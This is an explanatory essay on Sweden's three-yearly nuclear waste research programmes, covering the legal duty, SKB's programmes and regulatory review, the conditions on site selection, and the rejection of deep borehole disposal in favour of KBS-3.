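# Sweden's three-yearly research programmes for nuclear waste, and whether such reviews could discipline AI safety research

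## Who must submit the programme and how it is reviewed

Since 1984, Swedish law has made companies that hold nuclear reactors responsible for the research needed to dispose of their waste. Every three years they must submit to the state a written programme of this research, called a *Fud-program* after the Swedish words for research, development and demonstration. A regulator reviews the programme, outside bodies comment on it, and the government decides whether it meets the law. The government may also attach conditions to later research. The latest programme dates from September 2025, and the government approved it in June 2026.

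### What the owners have to dispose of

Sweden's nuclear plants produce four kinds of waste, each with its own destination. Spent fuel, the uranium fuel removed from a reactor after some years of use, holds nearly all the radioactivity in the system. Short-lived low- and intermediate-level waste is mostly filters, resins, protective clothing and scrap from running and dismantling the plants, and it loses most of its radioactivity within a few hundred years. It goes to SFR, a repository in the rock under the seabed at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. Workers are now enlarging SFR, and World Nuclear News' *Skanska contracted for Swedish repository expansion work* gives 2030–2031 as the expected start of test operation for the complete facility. Long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste, such as steel parts that sat close to a reactor core, needs isolation for much longer.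 Its planned repository, SFL, is the only facility in the system still without a licence. Very low-level waste goes into shallow landfills beside the plants.

Spent fuel stays dangerous for something like 100,000 years, and nobody can test a container for that long. Researchers instead measure how copper corrodes, clay ages, fuel dissolves and groundwater moves through cracks in the rock, all slow processes that could damage a repository. They then use models to project those measurements forward, through earthquakes and ice ages. Some measurements take years underground. SKB, the waste company that writes the programme, has run field tests in the Äspö laboratory, a set of tunnels near Oskarshamn in south-east Sweden, and is now ending them.

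Under its KBS-3 method, SKB will seal spent fuel in copper canisters with a cast-iron insert, surround each canister with bentonite (a clay that swells when wet) and leave it about 500 metres down in crystalline rock. According to SKB's account of the licensing, the government licensed the spent fuel repository at Forsmark on 27 January 2022, together with a plant at Oskarshamn that will put the fuel into canisters. Construction began in January 2025. SKB expects to build for ten years before it can dispose of any fuel, and to extend the tunnels gradually after that (*Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*). The finished site will have more than 60 kilometres of tunnels and some 6,000 canisters, according to All Things Nordic's *Nuclear waste repository in Sweden second only to Finland* (2025).

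### The owners, their company and the reviewers

Reactor owners, the companies licensed to hold or operate a nuclear power reactor, must by law submit the programme. The four owners are Forsmarks Kraftgrupp, Ringhals, OKG (which owns the Oskarshamn reactors) and Barsebäck Kraft. A chart by Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, a government inquiry into the licensing of new reactors, lists twelve reactors under these companies. Six of them still produce electricity. Barsebäck Kraft's two reactors closed years ago, but the duty still applies to the company because it holds them.

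The four have given the task of writing the programme to SKB, the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company, which the nuclear power companies own. SKB does or commissions the research, builds the repositories and answers the reviewers. This is efficient because one body plans for all the waste, but it also means that the company with the most at stake in its own method writes the research plan.

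The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, SSM) reviews the programme. It took over in 2008 from two older authorities, one of which, the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), had led the reviews since 1992. Before SKI, a small agency called the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel reviewed the programmes.

For most of the programme's history, the government also received advice from the Council for Nuclear Waste, a standing group of scientists that gave its own opinion on each programme, independently of the regulator. The Council no longer exists. It had already been dismantled when the government decided on the 2022 programme, according to *Government gives a go-ahead to SKB's R&D programme* by MKG, a campaign group that environmental organisations set up to scrutinise the waste programme.

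### The duty in the Act

Sections 10 to 12 of the Act on Nuclear Activities (1984:3) create the duty to submit a programme. Under section 10, anyone who carries on nuclear activity must take the measures needed to handle and dispose of the resulting waste safely and to dismantle the facilities safely. Section 11 applies only to reactor owners, who must also see to the "comprehensive" research and development that those measures require. Under section 12, each owner must draw up a programme for this research, or have one drawn up, in consultation with the other owners, and submit it every third year for review and evaluation.

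The programme must contain an overview of all the measures that may become necessary and a more detailed plan of the measures that the owners intend to take within a period of at least six years. The overview keeps SKB from leaving out waste for which it has no worked-out solution. Because a new programme is due every three years, successive six-year plans overlap. A test that SKB schedules for the fifth year of one plan should reappear in the next, either under way or delayed, and a reviewer can compare the two documents.

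The word "comprehensive" translates the Swedish *allsidig*, literally "all-sided". A programme could describe excellent research on copper canisters and still fail to be all-sided. How broad the research must be is a matter of interpretation. Ingvar Persson, then chief lawyer at SKI, wrote in his preface to Blomstrand's *Svensk kärnenergi* (2005), a history of Swedish nuclear legislation, that the safest way to interpret the Act is by the purposes shown in its preparatory documents. On that advice, a dispute over the word would be considered in light of what the legislators of the early 1980s wanted.

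The ordinance to the Act (1984:14) fills in the procedure. Section 25 is the basis for handing the programme to SSM, which receives it in September of every third year. Section 26 gives SSM four matters to evaluate:

- planned research and development
- the research results that the owners report
- alternative methods of handling and storage
- the measures that the owners intend to take

The second item lets a reviewer judge the programme by past performance as well as by promises. The third requires SSM to look at alternatives even when SKB would rather discuss only KBS-3.

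*Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026), the 74-page review of the latest programme by Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM), says its main purpose is to judge whether the planned measures make it likely that the owners will meet their general duties under section 10. This is a modest standard, since the review does not certify that any repository is safe. Safety is judged in the licensing of each facility. After the government has granted a licence, SSM must still approve safety reports before construction, test operation and routine operation. The programme therefore covers licensed facilities in broad outline and gives most space to those still without a licence.

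The duty covers waste from the owners' reactors and from SKB's own facilities. It does not formally cover radioactive waste from hospitals, industry or research, although SSM notes that the owners have agreed through private contracts to accept such waste in the same repositories.

Parliament amended the Act twice in 2026 but left these three sections unchanged. The amending act of 13 May, *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, the official statute book, 2026), removes section 15 a, which had barred owners from restarting reactors that had closed for good. A second amending act, which has the same title and is dated 18 June, rewords the rules on revoking licences and on supervision. *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (1984:14) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), which amends the ordinance, does not change sections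 25 and 26 either.

New reactors may bring a larger change. The present arrangement assumes a few owners with one common company, which new entrants might not join. *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, 2025), an inquiry report, sets out a waste system for new nuclear power. According to a summary by SGU, the Geological Survey of Sweden, one of its proposals is that each company draw up its own programme and then carry out the research it needs. The inquiry saw no need for all the nuclear companies to coordinate their research. SSM (2025) objected in December that a national strategy should encourage such coordination. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the Swedish model, because joint authorship is easy to arrange among four companies with a shared subsidiary and much harder among competitors.

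### Why 1984, and how SKB counts to eighteen

Research on disposal was already under way when Parliament passed the 1984 Act. The Stipulation Act of 1977 had required owners of new reactors to prove that they could deal safely with the waste before loading fuel, and the industry began the KBS studies in response. The 1984 Act replaced that one-off test with a continuing responsibility. According to SSM, Parliament's decision settled the terms for disposal and who was responsible for it.

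SKB's forerunner, Svensk Kärnbränsleförsörjning (SKBF), published the first programme in February 1984. The foreword to SKBF's *Kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg* (1984) gives its aim as meeting the new Act's reporting requirement. Together with the KBS-3 report of May 1983, the programme was the basis for the application to load fuel into Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, the last reactors that Sweden started. Every later programme has come from owners whose reactors were already running or had already closed, so no later review has determined whether a finished reactor could start.

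SKB calls the 2025 programme its eighteenth, but a series at three-year intervals from 1986 to 2025 has only fourteen programmes. The programme of February 1984 makes fifteen. SKB's announcement doesn't list the programmes it counts. The count probably also includes supplements, which SKB had to submit when the government wanted more than a programme contained. SKB submitted one in 1994, to the 1992 programme, and another in 2000, to the 1998 programme. These bring the total to seventeen, which still leaves one unexplained.

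### Two rounds, from submission to decision

SKB submitted the 2022 programme, which focuses on 2023 to 2028, in September 2022. SSM sent it out for comment, and the Council for Nuclear Waste gave the government its opinion in December. SSM gave its opinion on 22 March 2023 and found that the programme complied with the law. MKG, which is not a neutral observer, calls the Council's opinion the more critical of the two.

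After that the file stayed with the government for nine months. In October the government invited SKB to respond to both opinions. SKB replied on 8 November, and by MKG's account it endorsed everything in SSM's opinion and did not mention the Council's at all. The decision came on 20 December 2023 (MKG has the 21st). The government found that the programme met the requirements of the Act, and it set three conditions:

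- Before drafting the 2025 programme, SKB had to ask SSM how it should report research on facilities that already had a licence.
- The programme had to go on covering plans for preserving information about the repositories.
- The owners and SKB had to consider carefully the remaining points in the opinions of SSM and the Council.

These conditions are light. One concerns the form of the next report and another continues an existing practice. The last sounds broad, but it only requires SKB to "consider" advice, which the company can then decline. Their timing weakened them further. They arrived fifteen months after submission, when the first year of the six-year plan was almost over and SKB had 21 months left before the next programme was due.

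SKB submitted that next programme on 30 September 2025, according to its press release. It has five chapters: an introduction, a description of the waste system, a plan for carrying it out, continued research and development, and a chapter on working methods, skills and resources. SSM invited about 50 organisations to comment by 31 December. Thirty replied, ten of them only to say that they had no comments.

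The replies vary widely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (KVA, 2025) went through selected chapters page by page and pointed out, among other things, that final responsibility for a sealed repository should rest with the state. Stockholms universitet divided the chapters among specialists, including radiation protection researchers, for its *Yttrande avseende Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s Fud-program 2025* (2025). Milkas (2025), an environmental group, wanted the safety reports for the licensed repositories to go to courts, municipalities, environmental groups and the public before any government takes a final decision. The programme review cannot deliver that, but its consultation round is one of the few regular occasions for such a group to address the regulator about the whole system, so the group raises all its concerns.

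A case officer and a working group of eleven at SSM wrote the review. SSM sent its opinion, *Fud-program 2025* (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, 2026), to the government on 27 March 2026, with the review and a compilation of the comments attached. SSM judged the research sufficiently comprehensive and the planned measures sufficiently suited to their purpose. It also found that SKB had met the three conditions from 2023 and had taken account of the earlier comments from SSM and the Council in all essential respects.

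SSM then asked the government to declare that the owners had fulfilled their duty under section 12. It also asked for one condition, that SKB consult SSM before the 2028 programme about the repository for long-lived waste. SSM asked the government only to urge the owners and SKB to heed the other comments in the review, whereas in 2023 considering such comments had been a condition.

The government decided on 18 June 2026, less than twelve weeks after SSM's opinion. It approved a continuation of the programme, according to the Government Offices' announcement, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). Approval and conditions are separate matters under section 12, so the approval does not show whether the government also adopted the condition SSM had proposed. Either way, the quicker decision gives SKB about 27 months to act on anything the government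 asked for, six more than in the previous round.

### What gives the duty force

The government's main instrument is its power under section 12 to set whatever conditions are necessary for the continued research and development. It can use this power every three years without having to show that anyone has broken the law. The conditions are binding, whereas section 12 requires the owners only to state what they intend to do, not to carry out the plan as written. If SKB drops a planned experiment, the question is whether the owners still meet the general research duty in section 11, which is much harder to answer than whether SKB complied with a condition.

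Ordinary sanctions back the conditions. *The Act on Nuclear Activities (1984:3)*, an unofficial English translation, lists the sanctions as they stood some years ago. The supervisory authority could issue orders and attach a conditional fine, which fell due if the recipient did not comply. It could use the fine for breaches of sections 10 to 12 as well as for breaches of conditions. If an owner still did not act, the authority could have the work done at the owner's expense. Breaking a condition, on purpose or through negligence, was also a crime punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison.

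The financing system ties the programme to the owners' interests more steadily than any of these threats. Under section 13 of the Act, licence holders bear the costs of everything that sections 10 to 12 require. A separate financing act makes them pay in advance, through fees to the state-run Nuclear Waste Fund, and provide collateral in case the fund falls short. SKB calculates the costs from the plans in the programme. Its latest cost report, SKB's *Plan 2025* (2025), came out in November 2025, two months after the programme. It covers costs from 2027 onward and is the basis for the fees and collateral for 2027–2029. If a review leads SKB to plan more research or a later opening date, the next estimate should reflect the change. A plan that leaves out necessary work makes the estimate too low, so the state has a financial reason, as well as a safety one, to read the programme closely.

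The programme's link to operating licences is looser than its 1984 origin might suggest. Under the Act, the government cannot stop the reactors simply by rejecting a programme. If it finds a programme inadequate, its direct remedy is to set conditions, such as requiring a supplement. In the older translation, the issuer of a licence could also revoke it if the owner had not observed section 11 or 12 "and there are extraordinary reasons from a safety perspective", so a poor research programme was not enough by itself. Separately, a licence could be revoked if the owner had materially neglected its section 13 duties to pay the costs and keep an organisation capable of the work. Parliament reworded the revocation section in June 2026, so the grounds may now differ.

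Revocation would in any case be an awkward sanction. According to the same translation, the duty to deal with the waste continues after the licence ends, until the owner has fulfilled it. Revoking the licence of a company with running reactors would cut off the income that pays for the research. The threat would mean very little to Barsebäck Kraft, which has no reactors left to run.

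## The 1992 programme and the conditions on choosing a site

In December 1993 the government accepted SKB's 1992 programme but required a supplement, partly because reviewers could not tell how the company meant to choose a site for the spent fuel. SKB published a long reply, so readers can trace this condition from the first feasibility studies to the choice of Forsmark in 2009.

### A first tenth of the fuel

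The 1992 programme was the first in the series with "demonstration" in its name. In its main report, *Treatment and final disposal of nuclear waste* (1992), SKB argued that it knew enough to settle on a system design, name candidate sites and adapt a repository to the local rock. It planned to build a plant for sealing fuel into canisters next to the central interim store at Oskarshamn, and a repository on a site it had not yet found.

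SKB wanted to build only part of the repository at first. It would dispose of 5–10% of the fuel, evaluate the results and then decide whether to expand. Until then, it would keep the option of retrieving the canisters. It aimed to begin this demonstration disposal in 2008.

The idea of a demonstration facility came from the review of the 1989 programme, when the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel objected to SKB's plan to decide on the final design around 2000. The Board argued that Sweden would probably be the first country to take such a decision for crystalline rock, while other countries were still debating and might find safer or cheaper methods. It wanted a demonstration facility in place of the full repository, and the government asked SKB to explore the possibility. SKB adopted the idea, though it insisted that it had no doubts about the method. It wanted to show non-experts that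 it could site, license and operate such a facility, but conceded that no field test could demonstrate long-term safety.

In 1992 SKB also changed its plan for finding a site. It had meant to survey and drill at three sites, then dig a shaft or tunnel at two of them to examine the rock at repository depth, a step called detailed characterisation. It now planned to survey and drill at two sites and carry out detailed characterisation at one. It would start with municipalities that showed interest on their own initiative.

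SKB justified this with its own safety assessment, SKB 91, in which it had concluded that a repository's safety depends only slightly on the rock's ability to hold back leaking radioactive substances. The rock mainly has to give the canisters and the clay stable surroundings. SKB had already investigated about ten areas extensively, with several deep boreholes in each, and thought that most of the areas it had looked at would probably qualify. It wrote that land use, transport, public opinion and infrastructure were "in practice decisive" once a site met the safety and technical requirements.

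### What the reviewers could not work out

The regulator SKI and the Council for Nuclear Waste (then abbreviated KASAM) both supported the main line. SKI thought it a good strategy to build in stages, and the Council called KBS-3 a reasonable choice for the demonstration, according to extracts in the supplement itself, SKB's *Treatment and Final Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1994). However, SKB had changed how it selected sites since 1989, and both bodies complained that they could not see which methods or criteria it would now use. Other reviewers asked what each phase would include, what SKB had to finish before starting the next one, and why it would pick one municipality over another.

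SKB's background report *Siting of a deep repository* (1992) has headings for safety-related, technical and societal criteria, and the main report has a table of siting factors. But SKB also wrote in the main report that it could compensate for most unfavourable factors, for instance by drilling more where the rock was uneven or by building roads and housing where a place lacked them. A reviewer could fairly ask which conditions would rule a site out.

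The government sided with the reviewers on 16 December 1993. It found that the programme met the requirements of section 12, and it required SKB to supplement it with:

- the criteria and methods for selecting suitable sites
- a programme for specifying the design of the encapsulation plant and the repository
- a programme for the safety assessments SKB intended to make
- an analysis of how each measure and decision would influence later ones

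The condition came late for the first municipalities. SKB had been in contact with Storuman, in the inland north, about a feasibility study since October 1992, a month after it submitted the programme. When SKB delivered the supplement in August 1994, a second study was under way in neighbouring Malå, so it was explaining a selection process it had already started.

### SKB's answer

SKB opened the supplement with the analysis of decisions and distinguished two ways a step can commit a project. A step may change the waste physically, making it difficult or impossible to go back, or it may use up so much money that nobody can afford to switch. Siting, at about SEK 500 million, involved no technical commitment. Detailed characterisation would cost another SEK 900 million and, if it went well, would settle the choice of site. Nothing would happen to the fuel itself until encapsulation began,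 in 2007 at the earliest.

SKB expected to have invested about SEK 5,000 million in the plant and the repository by the end of the demonstration, 4,000 million of it before filling the first canister. Retrieving the roughly 400 canisters would cost another 600 million. Turning back was technically possible, but SKB would make that decision after spending most of the money, and it wrote in the same document that it expected to expand the repository to full scale.

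SKB sorted its siting factors into four groups. Safety covered groundwater chemistry, the mechanical stability of the rock, how fast water could carry corrosive or radioactive substances through it, and the risk of future drilling or mining at the site. Technology covered construction and transport. The other two groups covered competing land uses and effects on the local community, including public opinion.

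SKB then listed conditions that would count against a site at each stage. When it had only maps and existing data, it would avoid abnormal groundwater, very mixed rock, known deformation zones, faults that had moved since the last ice age, areas where deep groundwater rises to the surface, and rock that might attract prospecting. Once it had drilled, it could abandon a site because of oxygen in the groundwater, valuable ores, several water-bearing fracture zones close together, or extreme mechanical properties. Local interest was a secondary point in a site's favour.

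This went further than the 1992 table because it gave reasons for leaving a site. The criteria were still loose, since SKB defined most of them in words and by comparison with normal Swedish bedrock, so most Swedish bedrock would meet them. One of the few figures was a groundwater pH of 6–9. SKB expected the chemistry to be favourable at most sites, and it put off setting numerical ranges until just before the site investigations.

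SKI was partly responsible for this, because the position it took in its own review left it poorly placed to demand a precise scoring system. It had told SKB that ranking sites to find the best one was not meaningful, since nobody could determine the local groundwater flow without extensive investigation. It asked SKB instead to reject poor sites early, because the company would become more committed to a site the longer it worked there.

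SKB set out the procedure for choosing a site more firmly than the criteria. It would begin with general studies of the whole country, then carry out feasibility studies in five to ten municipalities. Each feasibility study would last one or two years and rely mainly on existing data, with no deep boreholes. In the overview chapter of the 1992 programme, SKB had described such studies only as "possible". Full site investigations, with drilling, would follow in at least two places, at about SEK 100 million each. SKB also committed to publishing the general studies before selecting the first site, and the results of all the feasibility studies before selecting the second. A municipality had to be interested before SKB would drill there.

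SKB did not change its siting strategy. Some critics had feared that the need for jobs would steer the search more than safety would. They wanted SKB to survey perhaps several hundred sites, narrow them down to the best and build there even against local opposition. Others wanted the authorities to play a larger part in the early stages. SKB replied that the interim store gave it time to look for a site that was both safe and locally acceptable, so it could not defend a plan that assumed it would have to force a repository on anyone. It rejected detailed regulation of the search and wanted the comprehensive review to wait until it had a site to propose. It did agree that municipalities should have money to take part and to commission independent opinions, and that the state had to solve the funding problem. Four years later, in *RD&D-Programme 98* (1998), SKB was still arguing for such resources.

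The government made its next decision on 18 May 1995. According to the extract in SKB's *General Siting Study 95* (1995), it found that SKB should present its general studies and feasibility studies together in future programmes under section 12, as background for the siting work. This brought the search for a site into the three-yearly reviews, where SKI, the Council and everyone in the consultation round could comment on it. SKB had already put the figures of five to ten municipalities and at least two sites in writing, so anyone could later hold the company to its own plan.

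### From eight municipalities to Forsmark

SKB admitted in its *RD&D-Programme 95* (1995) that the feasibility studies were taking longer than it had predicted in 1992. It eventually studied eight municipalities: Storuman, Malå, Östhammar, Oskarshamn, Nyköping, Tierp, Älvkarleby and Hultsfred.

Voters in Storuman rejected further work in a 1995 referendum, and voters in Malå did the same in 1997. SKB left both places. The other six either had nuclear facilities or were near a municipality that did. Östhammar contains Forsmark, Oskarshamn has reactors and the interim store, and Nyköping has the Studsvik research site. A municipality that volunteered for a study also had to consider what would happen if it changed its mind, because the government could override a municipal veto in certain cases. KASAM examined that power in 1996, when municipalities were deciding whether to take part.

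In December 2000 SKB published its case for the next step in *Integrated account of method, site selection and programme*. It wanted to start test drilling at Simpevarp in Oskarshamn, at Forsmark and in an area north of Tierp, and to study Nyköping further, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The councils in Tierp and Nyköping declined. SKB drilled at the two remaining areas, which *The early stages of implementing geological disposal*, a British review of how several countries selected sites, identifies as Forsmark and Laxemar-Simpevarp.

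SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, a year after it had once hoped to begin disposal. SKB said it chose the site for its rock, which has few water-bearing fractures at repository depth. Persson (2014), in *The Division of Responsibilities between the State and Power Companies*, dates the licence application to 2011.

### What would have happened anyway

Local consent would have reduced the number of possible sites with or without the condition. SKB was already looking for willing municipalities in 1992, and it said the permit for detailed characterisation required a municipality that was in favour. Voters ruled out Storuman and Malå, and councils ruled out Nyköping and Tierp. None of the four dropped out because SKB had applied a siting factor and found the rock unsuitable.

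Geology would also have influenced the choice. SKB and SKI agreed that nobody could judge a site without drilling, and SKB had planned to investigate two sites before the government asked for anything more. The water-bearing fractures that counted against Laxemar were on the 1994 list of reasons for abandoning a site, but they were already in the 1992 table, so SKB would surely have compared the two sites on this point anyway.

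The published range of five to ten municipalities is more likely to have had a real effect. After the northern referendums, SKB could have gone straight to Oskarshamn and Forsmark, where it already ran facilities. Studies there would have brought the total to four, one short of its own minimum, but SKB went on to complete eight. This evidence is only suggestive, because the company may have wanted spare candidates for its own reasons. Still, the condition had made SKB publish a number, and the 1995 decision gave reviewers a regular occasion to check the count of studies against it.

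The analysis of how each step binds later ones had the least effect on what followed. In 1994 SKB described detailed characterisation as a separate stage with its own permit, which would let the authorities review the choice of site before digging began and the results before construction. In 2011, however, it applied directly for a licence to build and operate the repository, based on investigations from the surface. The 1993 condition required SKB to describe its sequence of decisions but not to follow it.

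## Demands to study alternatives to the chosen disposal method

In January 2000 the government told SKB to describe the research needed to bring disposal in boreholes several kilometres deep up to the level of KBS-3, so that reviewers could compare the two methods fairly. SKB described the research, estimated that it would take about 30 years and cost SEK 4 billion, and declined to do it. The regulator agreed with the company. The reviewers must evaluate alternative methods, and successive reviews made SKB explain them better but did not make it develop one.

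### Recycling, storage and other mined repositories

In the supplement it submitted that December, SKB first ruled out the ideas it thought least practical. Putting the fuel in the sea, under the seabed or beneath an ice sheet would conflict with international agreements. Launching it into space would cost too much, and after an accident the containers could land anywhere. That left transmutation, long-term supervised storage, and disposal in deep rock.

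Transmutation turns long-lived radioactive elements into shorter-lived ones by bombarding them with neutrons. A plant first dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the long-lived elements, which then go into new fuel for a special reactor. The new fuel must contain no uranium, because uranium would produce more plutonium in the reactor. The cycle has to run several times. Drawing on an American study, SKB estimated that it would take about 100 years to develop such a system and treat the fuel. Some long-lived waste would remain, so Sweden would still need a repository. SKB also pointed out that Swedish law prohibited new reactors.

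Uppsala University objected that political and economic conditions can change quickly, according to the summary of comments in SKI's *The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate's Review Statement* (2001). The university was right, since by 2025 a government inquiry was working out how to handle waste from new Swedish reactors. The technical objection has held up better. Several countries were working on reactors that would leave shorter-lived waste, but technical difficulties and high costs were slowing progress, according to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017).

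Sweden now stores its spent fuel under supervision, in pools at the central interim store at Oskarshamn. SKB thought this could continue for up to a couple of hundred years if someone maintained the plant. It called this the "zero alternative", meaning what happens if nobody builds a repository. Nils-Axel Mörner of Stockholm University had proposed Dry Rock Deposit, a form of supervised storage that would last thousands of years. Containers would stand in a cavern inside a hill that drains without pumps, while later generations looked for something better. SKB objected that heat and oxygen would make it hard to show that the containers would last. It also argued that any store is safe only while people maintain it, and that this breaks the international waste convention's rule against placing undue burdens on future generations.

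Two of the designs for disposal in rock were mined repositories at roughly the depth of KBS-3. "Very Long Holes" would have three parallel tunnels, each about five kilometres long, with larger canisters lying in them. It would use the same barriers and materials as KBS-3, but SKB thought it would be harder to build and operate safely. WP-Cave, which the company WP-system proposed in the 1980s, would pack the fuel tightly inside a buffer five metres thick, with a cage of tunnels and boreholes to lead groundwater around it. The fuel would get so hot that the repository would have to stay open for about a century of air cooling.

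### How a deep borehole would isolate the fuel

SKB's reference design has about 40 boreholes, each around 4,000 metres deep. Each hole is 1.4 metres wide down to about 2,000 metres and 0.8 metres wide below that. Crews would stack the canisters in the lower half, in a buffer that mainly serves to hold them in place. The holes are about 500 metres apart, partly because the fuel gives off heat and partly because the holes may not be straight. SKB allowed for a deviation of one or two degrees from vertical, and two degrees over 4,000 metres would shift the bottom of a hole about 140 metres sideways.

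KBS-3 relies first on the copper canister, whereas a borehole relies mainly on the rock. Groundwater at borehole depths is very salty and exchanges little with the water above, and SKB said it was assumed to be practically stagnant for up to millions of years. If that assumption holds, substances leaking from the canisters would decay to harmless levels before they reached the surface. The depth would also protect the waste better from ice ages and from people who might dig or drill into it.

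Temperature, salinity and rock stress all increase with depth and can damage anything put down the hole. SKB therefore could not count on the canister, which in this design is titanium filled with concrete, to last much more than 1,000 years. In 2000 the technology for drilling such deep holes at that width did not exist, and SKB wrote that knowledge of conditions at great depth was very limited. SKI doubted that crews could place canisters in a controlled way at that depth, or retrieve one that ended up in the wrong position.

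### From a clearer account to a condition

The demonstration stage in the 1992 programme would have let SKB back out of KBS-3, but would not have given it another method to switch to. SKB commissioned several studies of deep boreholes from the end of the 1980s, but none of the government's conditions on the 1992 programme concerned boreholes.

In its December 1996 decision on the 1995 programme, the government told SKB to carry out a system analysis of the entire disposal system, according to SKI's *The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate's Evaluation of SKB's RD&D Programme 98*. In March 1998 SKI and SSI, the radiation protection institute that shared supervision, set out in a joint memorandum what an account of the choice of method should contain. SKB said that two chapters of its next programme, submitted that September, gave a broader account of KBS-3 and the alternatives than previous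 programmes had.

SKI accepted that KBS-3 was the most suitable method, but found the argument for it badly structured and hard for the public to follow. On 24 January 2000 the government went further, requiring SKB to explain what would happen if nobody built a repository and to set out the scope and content of the research needed to compare boreholes with KBS-3 on equal terms. It also set two conditions on the choice of sites.

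In the second of these demands, the government asked SKB only to describe work on boreholes, though it could have told SKB to start that work. About a month later, SKB's director of safety and technology presented the programme at a conference in Arizona. *The Next Step in the Swedish Program* (Hedman 2000) described the programme as focused on establishing "general acceptance of the preferred method" and of SKB's candidate sites.

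### What SKB delivered

SKB met the condition with desk studies. It supported the supplement with five background reports on method, including one on the borehole programme and another on what other countries do with their spent fuel. It also published *Very deep borehole* (Harrison 2000), a 67-page study from a Dutch engineering firm, which reported the company Deutag's opinion on drilling the holes. For KBS-3, by contrast, SKB was developing and testing equipment at full scale in the Äspö laboratory and in a separate laboratory for canisters.

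The estimate of 30 years and SEK 4 billion covered only the work needed before SKB could assess the safety of boreholes as well as it had assessed that of KBS-3. Finding a site, obtaining licences and building would come later. The SEK 4 billion was about a twelfth of what SKB then expected the rest of the waste programme to cost, SEK 47 billion. SKB wrote that there was no evidence that boreholes would be safer than KBS-3, even if they could meet every requirement, and that they would cost considerably more. It said it would concentrate its resources on building a KBS-3 repository.

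SKB also compared the four repository designs against a list of requirements, and KBS-3 came out best overall. This was partly because of how SKB interpreted the requirements. It took the rule against burdening future generations to mean, among other things, that a method should not take too long to develop. That counted against methods that had received little research, and SKB itself had decided which methods to research.

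SKB also required that later generations be able to take the fuel out again if they wished, which is difficult with boreholes. SOS-Tierp, a local group, accused the company of using "retrievability" to dismiss rival methods. The group had a point, because SKB's summary of the requirements in Swedish law and international agreements does not include retrievability. But some of SKB's reasons for preferring KBS-3 did not depend on how it interpreted the requirements. The unknown behaviour of canisters and buffer in hot, salty, highly stressed rock would have counted against boreholes under any fair set of requirements.

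### What the regulators asked for next

SKI sent the supplement to sixty organisations, received forty-five replies and held public hearings with SSI in the areas where SKB wanted to work. On 13 June 2001 it told the government that SKB had supplied what the condition required, and that deep boreholes were not a realistic alternative. SKI thought that SEK 4 billion was too low. It gave several technical reasons for its view:

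- The choice of canister material, buffer and drilling fluid was still open, which would make it hard to assess the safety of the whole system.
- The chemistry at that depth might require substantial basic research.
- Drilling, barrier design and safety assessment would depend on one another more closely than in a method based on existing technology.
- Nobody could guarantee that the work would get the international support that KBS-3 had.

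The next day the government's scientific advisers, KASAM (2001), proposed that the government accept the KBS method as a planning premise for the siting work.

SSI was less willing to drop boreholes. According to SKI's compilation of the comments, SSI argued that a company can optimise radiation protection only by comparing different designs. The Environmental Code, Sweden's general environmental law, also required an application to describe alternatives, and SSI thought boreholes would be the suitable one. SKB might therefore have to add a safety assessment of boreholes by the time it applied to build a repository. SKI was very doubtful about requesting a complete assessment and said the choice of alternative for the application could wait.

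SKI asked only that SKB continue to follow and invest in other methods to about the same extent as before, at least until it had a licence to construct a repository. SKI added that this was in SKB's own interest, partly because it would let the company continue to justify its choice. That is a weak incentive, since a company that studies a rival method to justify its own can stop once it has enough material to reject the rival. KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, wanted SKB to continue giving substantial support to transmutation research. Uppsala University valued such research as a way to train students for the industry.

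SKI wanted the government to decide that autumn, and the site investigations went ahead on the basis of KBS-3. SKI had said that SKB should follow alternatives at least until it received a licence, which the government granted in January 2022. In that decision, the government held that no alternative method could count as the best, according to an extract in Milkas' *Remissvar* (2025), the environmental group's reply in the latest consultation round.

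Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM) must still evaluate alternative methods even though SKB now has its licence, but no heading in its review of the 2025 programme mentions them. The closest section covers what the owners could do if circumstances change. Neither the three conditions from December 2023 nor the one SSM proposed in March 2026 concerned alternative methods.

### One method or several

Much of the case for concentrating on KBS-3 was that it had already passed serious tests. In its 1999 safety assessment, SR 97, SKB calculated that the highest radiation levels from a KBS-3 repository would be less than a tenth of what the regulators allowed. Neither the review by SKI and SSI nor one by an international group of experts found anything that ruled the method out. Universities in Umeå and Lund, and physicists at Stockholm University, also supported KBS-3 in the consultation.

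Boreholes also fit poorly with a basic principle of Swedish nuclear safety, that protection should rest on several barriers. If the canister and buffer may fail after 1,000 years, the rock has to provide most of the protection after that. SKI could reasonably doubt whether further research would change this, because the heat, salt and pressure come with the depth that makes boreholes attractive.

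The municipality of Oskarshamn and the Kalmar county board both asked the regulators to clarify the status of KBS-3, since a council that allows drilling for one kind of repository wants to know that SKB will not later propose another. Oskarshamn also insisted that research on other methods continue in parallel at a reasonable level. The municipalities of Tierp and Älvkarleby wanted SKB to investigate disposal in boreholes further.

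Critics of the early choice could point out that the argument against boreholes was partly circular. SKI acknowledged that nobody could assess boreholes to the same standard as KBS-3 until the research programme was complete. SKB did not want to carry out the programme because it saw no evidence that boreholes were safer, but any such evidence was bound to be thin without the programme's data. The government's 2022 finding that there was no better alternative is open to the same objection, since no Swedish body with the money to develop one had tried. Other countries had not done the work either. The Council for Nuclear Waste reported in 2017 that the United States was still looking for a site to test boreholes.

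A smaller project might have broken the circle. SKI said SKB could assess parts of the borehole system separately, above all how well the rock would hold back leaking substances. That would have addressed the central claim for boreholes, that the deep water hardly moves, without SKB first having to solve the problems of drilling and canister design. SKI doubted that the results could be compared with anything, but they would still have shown whether the larger programme was worth considering. Such an assessment seems a better use of a few years than another survey of the literature.

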